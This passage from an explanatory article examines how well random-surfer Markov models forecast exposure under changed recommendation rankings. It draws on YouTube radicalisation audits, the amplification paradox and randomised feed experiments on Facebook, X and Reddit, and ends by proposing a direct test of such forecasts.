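The pooled chain's forecasts are wrong because the current item is evidence of which group a user probably belongs to. Visitors to B tend to choose B again because most of them are heavy users, not because visiting B changed them. A light user who tries B after the boost is still a light user, but the pooled chain applies B's row of probabilities, which mainly describes heavy users, and so predicts that the user will tend to stay there. The pooled chain also overstates the effect of reducing B's weight. If the site cuts the weight to a third instead, B's true share falls to 39 percent, while the pooled chain forecasts 15 percent.

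A platform that can follow individual users can detect this problem before it changes anything. In the pooled chain, a surfer currently on B has a 50.6 percent chance of choosing B ten clicks later, because the starting item has almost no influence by then. In the real records, that figure would still be 82 percent.

### Random walks on YouTube

YouTube is the best-studied real case. Critics have long feared that its recommendations lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones. In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) tested this partly with a random surfer. They sorted 349 channels into large media outlets and three political communities: the "intellectual dark web", the Alt-right, which embraces white supremacist ideas, and the Alt-lite, which disavows them but often flirts with them. They collected more than 2 million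 video recommendations and 10,000 channel recommendations between May and July 2019.

Each channel was a state, and the link weight from one channel to another was the number of times that recommendation appeared. Recommendations to channels outside the collection led to a single extra state called "Other". The surfer started at a channel in a given community, with popular channels more likely to be chosen, and took five steps. Reachability was the percentage of 10,000 such walks that visited a particular community at least once.

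| Walk | Channel recommendations | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite to Alt-right | 4% | 0.05% |
| Intellectual dark web to Alt-lite | 25% | 7% |
| Media to intellectual dark web | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Media to Alt-lite | just under 1% | 1.5% |

The video figures are probably too high. More than three quarters of the video recommendations led to "Other", so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did not let the surfer go there. The proportion was 81.5 percent for recommendations from Alt-lite channels. A surfer with an 18.5 percent chance of staying among the tracked channels at each click would stay there for five clicks in a row about once in 4,600 attempts. The researchers give more weight to the channel walks, which ended when the surfer reached "Other".

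The recommendations were not personalised, so the chances of each next step were the same for every surfer on a given channel. The paper also found that real people who had commented only on milder channels later began commenting on Alt-right ones, but this does not show whether recommendations led them there. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube recommendations and problematic content, concludes that the recommender can facilitate pathways to such content, but this does not establish how many viewers take them.

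### Bots with a viewing history

Researchers can include personalisation by using sock puppets, automated accounts or browsers that follow set viewing rules. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained about 100,000 of them for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos with one political leaning, then followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 videos.

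The training made a large difference. The first recommendation on the home page was a very right-wing video for 65.5 percent of very right-wing puppets but only 6.6 percent of very left-wing ones, so a single row of transition probabilities for the home page could not describe both groups.

Along the trail, the proportion of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth, then declined somewhat. The videos' political slant hardly changed. For very right-wing puppets, it went from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 to 1. Exposure to problematic channels was uneven, even though all the puppets followed the same rule. Only 36 percent of them received at least one problematic recommendation. The paper's totals work out to about 0.9 per puppet, so the puppets that received any received about 2.5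 on average.

Haroon and colleagues also found signs of a right-wing bias, whereas an audit with 360 bots in six political groups reached the conclusion in its title, *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*. Such results can depend on how researchers train the bots and label the videos. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their puppets always followed the recommendation and that they had no data on what real users click, which is a more important limit for forecasting.

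### What viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) analyzed the viewing records of a representative panel of more than 300,000 Americans. On average, viewers did not watch more radical content as months passed or as sessions grew longer, and their viewing closely matched what they read on other sites. But the records did not include the recommendations YouTube had shown them.

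In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to record the videos that 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations beside each video. They used existing lists to identify extremist channels, such as white supremacist ones, and "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as marginalised ones. Only 15 percent of participants watched anything from an alternative channel, and only 6 percent from an extremist one.

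They defined a rabbit hole by four conditions and applied them one after another.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new channel was of a more extreme type than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The viewer did not subscribe to it | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The viewer subscribed to no channel of its type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

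About half of the views of alternative and extremist videos came directly from other websites. Most of the views came from people who already subscribed to such channels. People subscribed to at least one alternative channel accounted for 93 percent of views of alternative videos.

This closely resembles the example with light and heavy users. When someone watching an alternative video followed a recommendation, it led to another alternative or extremist video 54 percent of the time. People watching other kinds of video almost never followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist one. A pooled chain would apply the 54 percent to everyone watching an alternative video, but the figure mainly describes subscribers. If a new ranking sent many non-subscribers to alternative videos, the pooled chain would forecast that they'd keep watching as subscribers do. In the records, non-subscribers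 who watched any alternative video averaged 0.2 minutes a week on them, compared with 62 minutes for subscribers.

### Comparing people with their own bots

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) compares what people watched with what they would have watched by following recommendations alone. Viewing records can't support this comparison on their own, and neither can bots that only follow recommendations. The study used sequences of 120 videos that Americans had watched between October 2021 and December 2022. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of a sequence, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the rest of the sequence. The other three followed fixed rules: take the first sidebar recommendation, pick one at random from the sidebar, or pick one at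 random from the home page.

The experiment used the histories of 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For people who watched mainly centrist news, the four bots ended up with similar videos. For heavy far-right viewers, all three rule-following bots watched less partisan videos than the person had. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003, on a scale where the standard deviation between videos was 0.08, so thirty more would widen it by roughly one standard deviation.

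A surfer who only follows recommendations therefore predicts the partisanship of centrists' viewing fairly well but that of the far right poorly, and no single correction would fix both. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects preferences and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. However, the real viewers were also using a site full of recommendations, and earlier ones may have helped form the habits that the bots copied, so the study does not quite compare viewing with and without recommendations.

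A second experiment measured how long past viewing affects YouTube's recommendations. Bots first copied what a far-right viewer watched, then switched to what a centrist watched. After about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had nearly vanished from the sidebar, whether the earlier history was 30 or 120 videos long. On the home page, a few remained after 90 videos, and they faded more slowly after the longer history. A model with only the current video as its state could not reproduce either effect.

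The data cover only desktop computers. They also come from after 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to reduce borderline content, so they can't show how the recommender behaved before that change. The bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected the response.

### Audits in 2026

Researchers still use simple scripted bots, which measure what a platform offers one kind of visitor. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used bots with no viewing history to study YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign. Each bot started from a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) ran bots from Kyrgyzstan and separately recorded recommendations from the home page, search, autoplay and the sidebar.

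How much personalisation an audit finds can depend on what its bots are scripted to do. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), bots that passively watched partisan videos did not get a meaningfully political feed, so the researchers also had them search for political channels.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days from election day in November 2024. The accounts represented 14 personas, built from US census data and the Pew Research Center's survey-based classification of political types. For each post, the model decided whether its persona would like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. Accounts with the same persona acted on the same instructions, but some showed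 X a different age, gender or location.

X's For You feed contained more right-leaning posts than the chronological feed for both left- and right-leaning personas, and fewer left-leaning posts for the right-leaning ones. Changing a persona's age, gender or location had almost no effect when the researchers pooled all the personas, but the effects on individual personas varied in size and direction. A pooled effect near zero can therefore hide increases for some users and decreases for others. Identifying the affected personas is harder, because significant effects were only about twice as common as chance would produce, so about half of them could be flukes.

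### The amplification paradox

Bots that follow recommendations encounter more and more fringe content, yet recommendations account for little of the fringe content that real people watch. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) presents a simulation in which both findings hold.

The simulation has 600 users, ordered politically from left to right, and 600 items on five topics. The two extreme topics, Far Left and Far Right, have 75 items each. Each user has a utility for each topic, which measures how much they like it. Only a few users strongly like the extreme topics. The recommender finds the 10 users with the most similar histories and suggests 20 items that those users chose and the current user has not yet seen. To create the initial histories, each user first makes about 60 choices, with probabilities proportional to utility.

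The researchers then erased one user's history at a time, gave that user a single starting item and tried two ways of choosing:

- **Blind following.** The user picks at random from the 20 recommendations. Wherever such users started, they saw more and more of the extreme topics. For those who started with a Far Right item, that topic's share of recommendations rose from about 13 percent to about 17 percent in 20 steps.
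- **Choice by preference.** The user is more likely to pick items with higher utility. Users who started in the centre rarely saw or chose extreme items. From no starting topic did users choose extreme items more often than they would have without the recommender.

The benchmark in the second case is what the user would consume by choosing from the whole catalogue in proportion to utility. If a topic would make up 25 percent of that consumption but makes up 50 percent with the recommender, the recommender amplifies it. On average, the recommender instead kept consumption of the extreme topics below the benchmark. The rise under blind following is also modest, since Far Right items already make up 12.5 percent of the catalogue.

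An example with a single list shows how much the choice rule matters. Suppose 3 of 20 recommendations are extreme. Ordinary users find each of these a tenth as attractive as the others, while fans, who make up 2 percent of users, find them ten times as attractive. The table shows the percentage of choices that go to extreme items, and how it changes if a new ranking doubles the number of extreme items.

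| | 3 extreme items | 6 extreme items |
|---|---|---|
| Surfer choosing at random | 15% | 30% |
| Ordinary users | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Fans | 64% | 81% |
| All users | 3.0% | 5.6% |

The random surfer overstates the level of exposure fivefold but gets the relative increase nearly right, because actual exposure almost doubles. It would be far off for the fans, whose share rises by only a quarter.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare their simulation to an existence proof. The simulation shows that a simple model with plausible settings can produce both findings, but not that YouTube works this way, and they did not test other settings. Nothing in the model depends on politics, so the same would happen with any niche subject, such as Japanese carpentry. The simulated users keep the same tastes throughout, which rules out radicalisation by assumption.

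### Heavy exposure behind a low average

Exposure can also be low on average but heavy for a few people. Chen and colleagues found that 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. The average across all participants was about half a minute a week, but the figures imply that this group spent roughly an hour a week each. For alternative channels, 1.7 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time, at roughly three hours a week each.

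Most of these people presumably wanted to watch, but the recommender is still relevant to them, since people with an alternative subscription received 53 percent of all recommendations for alternative videos. Brendan Nyhan, who co-wrote the study, told Dartmouth, his university, that YouTube was still "funneling" such content to subscribers. Some may also have subscribed because of recommendations made before 2019, which the study could not observe.

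The paper acknowledges that its rabbit-hole figures are a lower bound. One percent of participants followed a recommendation to an extremist channel under all four conditions, and one percent of a hundred million viewers would be a million people. The estimates for heavy viewers are also uncertain, because 0.6 percent of this sample is about seven people.

A forecaster should therefore report the spread of outcomes as well as the average, as Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) do in *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*. They had simulated users interact with a large commercial recommender and measured the popularity of the items these users received. For users who chose at random, popularity jumped at the first recommendation and then declined slightly on average, but it rose over time for 41 percent of them. Random choices alone would produce many rising and falling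 paths, so this figure does not show that the recommender treats some kinds of user differently. Showing that would require simulating different kinds of user.

### Modelling different users

The most direct remedy is to model each group with a separate chain and weight the results by each group's number of visits. This works only if users stay in their groups when the ranking changes. The table compares several forecasts of B's share in the opening example, where the true share is 61 percent.

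| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| One average user who chooses B half the time | 75% |
| Pooled chain using the last choice | 85% |
| Pooled chain using the last two choices | 91% |
| Two fixed groups, sorted by one choice before the change | 66% |
| Two fixed groups, sorted by the majority of three earlier choices | 63% |

Giving the pooled chain a longer memory makes the forecast worse. A surfer who has chosen B twice in a row looks almost certain to be a heavy user, so the forecast makes those whom the boost pushes towards B even more likely to stay. Sorting users once, by what they did before the change, avoids this. Sorting by even one earlier choice per user removes most of the error.

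Real groups are harder to find and may be very small. Hosseinmardi and colleagues sorted viewing histories into eight types of news diet. The far-right type had 144 histories, from 90 people, and only 17 of these belonged to its heaviest subgroup. So few histories might be enough to estimate moves between five broad categories, but not between individual videos. The model also needs separate recommendation lists for each group, because a personalised recommender shows different items to different groups.

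Whether people stay in their groups has to be checked with data. In the study by Chen and colleagues, participants' 2018 scores correlated with their 2020 scores at 0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism. Hostile sexism also predicted who watched extremist channels. But people whose attitudes are stable may still change what they watch.

A simpler option is to give each user or group its own starting probabilities v while everyone shares one transition matrix. This accounts for the many viewers who reach extremist videos from other websites. It works best when sessions are short. In the opening example before the boost, suppose light users start on B 10 percent of the time and heavy users 90 percent, and both then follow the pooled matrix. At α = 0.4, B's modelled shares are 18 and 82 percent, fairly close to the true 10 and 90. At α = 0.85, they are 37 and 63 percent, because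 the shared matrix pulls the two groups' shares closer together.

Simulated users can respond to the lists that the new ranking produces, which matters when the platform personalises those lists. The users' preferences should be based on measurements. Chen and colleagues recorded both the recommendations people saw and those they followed, which allows a rough estimate. For people watching alternative videos, 50 percent of the recommendations shown and 54 percent of those followed led to alternative or extremist channels. For people watching extremist videos, the figures were 54 and 74 percent. By odds, viewers of alternative videos were only about 1.15 times as likely to pick a video from these channels as another on the list, and viewers of extremist videos were 2.4 times as likely. Blind following is therefore a reasonable model of how viewers of alternative videos choose between types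 of video, but it fails for most other viewers.

Language-model personas could cover situations for which no such records exist. Morosini and colleagues argue that any bias in how the model plays a persona cancels out when they compare accounts with the same persona. The bias would not cancel out in a forecast of total exposure, which depends on how often each persona clicks, so a forecaster would have to check the personas' choices against those of real users. The forecaster would also have to reweight the personas by how common such people are on X, because the study gave each persona 80 accounts.

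## What experiments on live feeds show

The closest thing to a test of an exposure forecast is an experiment that changes the ranking for some randomly chosen real users and leaves it unchanged for others. Any difference between the groups comes from the ranking change and from how people and the platform respond to it. Most of these experiments measure exposure by the posts that appear in people's feeds, while the random surfer model measures it by shares of visits. The two measures should be fairly close in a feed that people scroll through post by post.

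### The ranking changes

Meta and outside academics ran several of the largest experiments together during the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, replaced the default ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, kept Facebook's ranking but ranked posts lower if they came from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's political leaning. Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, showed users fewer posts from sources that repeatedly publish misinformation. The sample sizes below come from Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school at Guess's university.

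Researchers can also run such experiments without a platform's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X's For You feed before the user saw it. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for political violence, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. They moved hostile posts far down the feed for some users and inserted extra ones for others.

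Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended this technique to three platforms and five new rankings. Two of these favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also demoted insults and outrage. Of the other three, one replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes, one replaced them with posts likely to interest both parties, and one added news.

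| Experiment | Users | Duration | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | October to December 2020 | Newest posts first |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 on Facebook | 24 September to 23 December 2020 | Like-minded sources demoted |
| Luo and colleagues | 200,000 on a Chinese short-video app | One week in 2022, plus eight weeks of follow-up | Celebrity bedtime videos boosted |
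| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | About seven weeks in 2023 | Algorithmic feed switched on or off |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | Seven days in 2024, after a three-day baseline | Hostile posts demoted or added |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit | Up to six months in 2024–25 | Five new rankings |

### Changes in what people saw

When researchers targeted a type of post, exposure to it moved in the intended direction. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that exposure to like-minded content on Facebook fell by about a third. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues cut exposure to untrustworthy sources in the feed by about 70 percent. On X, demoting hostile posts reduced the number people saw by 91 percent, and inserting extra ones raised it by 23 percent.

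The number of posts that a ranking moves is a poor guide to how much exposure changes. Before the change, participants in the study by Piccardi and colleagues saw an average of 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. Inserting 11 more hostile posts a day would have increased exposure by about 65 percent if people had seen them all. The actual increase was about a third of that, presumably because many of the extra posts were below the point where people stopped scrolling. In the other experiment, the extension demoted 85 hostile posts per user per day, five times as many as people normally saw. A forecaster therefore needs to know how far people scroll as well as how the order changes.

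Switching Facebook users to a chronological feed cut the share of uncivil content they saw by almost half, which fits the idea that engagement ranking favours such content. But it also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two thirds, perhaps because the default ranking had been demoting those sources. A forecast based only on removing engagement weights could have missed this increase.

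The chronological feed also reduced the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7 to 48.1 percent, and the share from sources on the other political side from 20.7 to 18.7 percent. The share from moderate and mixed sources grew instead, and people still saw about 2.6 like-minded posts for every one from the other side. Demoting one type of content does not necessarily promote its opposite, because the posts that rank next take its place.

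Gauthier and colleagues compared the first 100 posts that each person would see in X's algorithmic and chronological feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as expected from a ranking based on engagement. The change in sources is harder to predict from the ranking weights. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common in the algorithmic feed, while posts from political activists were 27 percent more common. Conservative posts were 20 percent more common and liberal posts were 3 percent more common.

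An earlier comparison found a similar tendency towards divisive content. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets from the algorithmic and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023, without changing anyone's feed. Tweets in the algorithmic feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards the other political side. Users also placed less value on the political tweets in that feed than on those in the chronological one, so higher engagement did not mean people wanted more such posts.

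The researchers then reranked the roughly 20 tweets collected for each user by whether the user wanted to see more like them. This reduced hostility overall, but mainly hostility towards the user's own side. It also removed many tweets from the other side, so ranking by what people ask for can narrow what they see.

#### Exposure and attitudes

Large changes in exposure led to small or undetectable changes in attitudes. Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarisation or knowledge, and Nyhan and colleagues found none on eight measures of political attitudes. Cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources had no measurable effect on attitudes, even among people who had seen a lot of them. In the X experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Stray and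 colleagues found that their rankings together narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

The groups whose exposure changes most may not be the ones whose attitudes change. On X, the algorithmic feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 percent for Democrats, and from 52.4 to 54.2 percent for Republicans and independents. But when Gauthier and colleagues switched users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, mainly Republicans and independents became more conservative in their opinions on policy and current events. The sample is too small to firmly establish this difference between the groups. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, including between the two parties.

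### How users compensated

People with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. Iyer puts the drop at 73 percent, but this seems to be a misreading. According to the same primer's account of another Meta experiment, the control group spent 73 percent more time on Facebook than the average US user. The volunteers were therefore unusually heavy users, and their responses may not be typical.

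Some of the lost time went to competitors. Over the whole study, people with chronological feeds spent 2.2 more hours on TikTok (a 36 percent increase) and 5.6 more hours on YouTube (20 percent). A forecast for a single platform would miss what they watched on the others.

When people leave, a type of content can make up a larger share of the feed and still get fewer views. If untrustworthy sources' share of a feed rises by two thirds but people see 40 percent fewer posts in total, they will see the same number of posts from those sources as before. The stationary distribution gives only shares, so a forecast of total exposure also needs the number of visits.

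Smaller changes to the feed had less effect on use. In the other Meta experiment that Iyer describes, removing reshared posts from Facebook reduced the time people spent there by about 5 percent. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts, though their sample was too small to rule out modest effects. Together, the five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced use by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who disliked the new feed could still see the old one on their phones.

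There is less evidence about searching. The 70 percent reduction in content from untrustworthy sources applies to the feed, and people who wanted such content could still search for it.

Following new accounts has a more lasting effect because each one adds a source to the user's feed. Among people who had been using X's chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who were switched to the algorithmic feed followed at least one conservative account by the end of the experiment, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who were switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not significantly change the types of account they followed.

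### After the old ranking returns

The X experiment suggests that restoring the old ranking on a real feed does not restore the old shares, as it would in a model with fixed weights. After seven weeks, Gauthier and colleagues recorded what participants' chronological feeds would contain. These feeds had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts for people who had been switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off would not have undone its effect, because people still followed the accounts they had found through it.

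This could explain why turning an algorithm on changed political opinions while turning one off did not. But participants had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. The content comparison uses only the few hundred participants who ran a browser extension, and it does not show how long they kept following the new accounts.

The Chinese sleep campaign tracked effects over a longer period. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and stopped for each user once one reminder video had appeared in their feed. About 18 percent of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. During that week, the videos telling people to go to bed increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the boost ended, and the mix of recommended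 videos still differed over the following eight weeks. A fixed-weight forecast would have shown no difference after the boost ended.

Luo and colleagues attribute this to the recommender, which they argue had shown some users too few celebrity videos to detect their interest. In their account, the campaign supplied the missing data, and the retrained ranking continued to reflect it. The persistence fits this explanation, but recommendations of games rose proportionally more than those of celebrity entertainment, which the theory does not obviously predict. Some users may also have formed a habit of using the app more.

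Piccardi and colleagues found that people who saw fewer hostile posts on X reported less anger and sadness while using the feed, but there was no significant difference in emotions in the survey after the experiment.

### Changing one feed and changing all of them

These experiments changed the feeds of a sample of users while most people kept the usual ranking. In the 2020 experiment, people with chronological feeds still saw posts from friends with algorithmic feeds, so the algorithm could still influence what those friends shared. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials suit outcomes that depend on each person separately, but not outcomes such as the polarisation of a whole society.

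Creators have little reason to respond to a small experiment. Suppose again that a new ranking triples topic B's weight, raising its share of visits from 10 to 25 percent. If only 1 percent of users get this ranking, B's share across the platform rises to 10.15 percent, which creators would hardly notice. If everyone gets it, B's visits rise by 150 percent. Creators might then double their output of equally attractive B posts, which would double B's weight again and raise its share to 40 percent. In that case, the small experiment would have correctly measured 25 percent for its own participants but underestimated B's share after the full launch by 15 percentage points.

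The training data also depend on how many people get the new ranking. X may learn from the clicks of a thousand people with a browser extension, but a thousand people are far too few to change a model trained on everyone. In a larger experiment, the two groups can affect each other. The Chinese app gave the boost to a tenth of its users, and if a shared model learned from their behaviour, the control group's recommendations may have changed too. The measured difference between the groups would then understate the boost's effect.

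Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate such effects. They expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation by more than their experiment did, because less polarised users share less polarising posts and creators would adapt to what the ranking rewards. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to write hostile posts that the new ranking does not detect.

Milli and colleagues point out that engagement ranking also affects the chronological feed used as a baseline, because it influences what people post and whom they follow. Comparing the two feeds today may therefore understate the algorithm's long-run effect.

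### The missing test

None of these studies published a forecast from a stationary distribution before the ranking change and compared it with later exposure, and no other published study appears to have done so. Milli and colleagues came closest. They preregistered hypotheses about the direction of several differences between the two Twitter feeds and found support for four of their five main hypotheses. But they did not predict the size of the differences, and they measured the feeds at only one point in time.

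In a direct test, the platform would first publish a forecast of how a new ranking would change each state's share of visits, before anyone received that ranking. It would choose states that outlast individual posts, such as topics or sources, and use recent logs to estimate P, v and α for different groups of users. It would find the new link weights by running the new ranking on past requests and combining the resulting lists with click rates for each position, which it could measure by shuffling a small fraction of lists at random.

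Next, the platform would randomly assign users to the old or the new ranking and compare the groups after a day, a week, a month, three months and a year. The forecast should predict the difference between the groups, because next year's news cannot be predicted from link weights. The simplest alternative is to predict no difference. For a single topic, the fixed-weight forecast is more accurate than that alternative exactly when the actual difference is in the predicted direction and more than half the predicted size.

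That standard is easy to meet. In the earlier example, a user chose topic B 10 percent of the time before a new ranking tripled topic B's weight, and the user's taste then moved halfway towards each month's consumption. The fixed-weight forecast for topic B's share is 25 percent.

| Month | B's actual share | Error of fixed-weight forecast | Error of no-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0 points | 15 points |
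| 3 | 49% | 24 points | 39 points |
| 12 | 64% | 39 points | 54 points |

The fixed-weight forecast is better at every date, although by month 12 it has missed most of the change. A harder test is to compare it with a forecast that runs the experiment for a week and assumes the difference will stay the same. In this example that also gives 25 percent, so the stationary distribution adds nothing to a short trial. The distribution would mainly be useful for comparing possible rankings before trying any of them on users.

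Two groups with the same ranking would also differ slightly by chance. The platform should split its control group in two and measure this difference to see how much of the forecast's error could be noise. After three months, it should return a random half of the treated users to the old ranking and keep tracking them. It could also train a second copy of the ranking model without the experiment's data. Comparing the two copies on similar users would help separate what the model had learned from changes in the users themselves.

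Outside researchers could run a smaller version. Stray and colleagues logged 196 million items that participants saw over six months, along with the participants' likes, shares and other responses. Researchers could register a forecast in advance and check it against records like these, at least for desktop users.

To estimate the effect of changing everyone's feed, the platform would have to switch whole countries or language communities to the new ranking at random, so that most creators and their audiences get the same ranking. There are few such communities, and they differ in many ways, so the estimates would be much less precise than those from an experiment on individuals. But if exposure changed far more in the switched communities than among individually switched users, the difference would indicate how much creators, friends and retraining contribute to the change.
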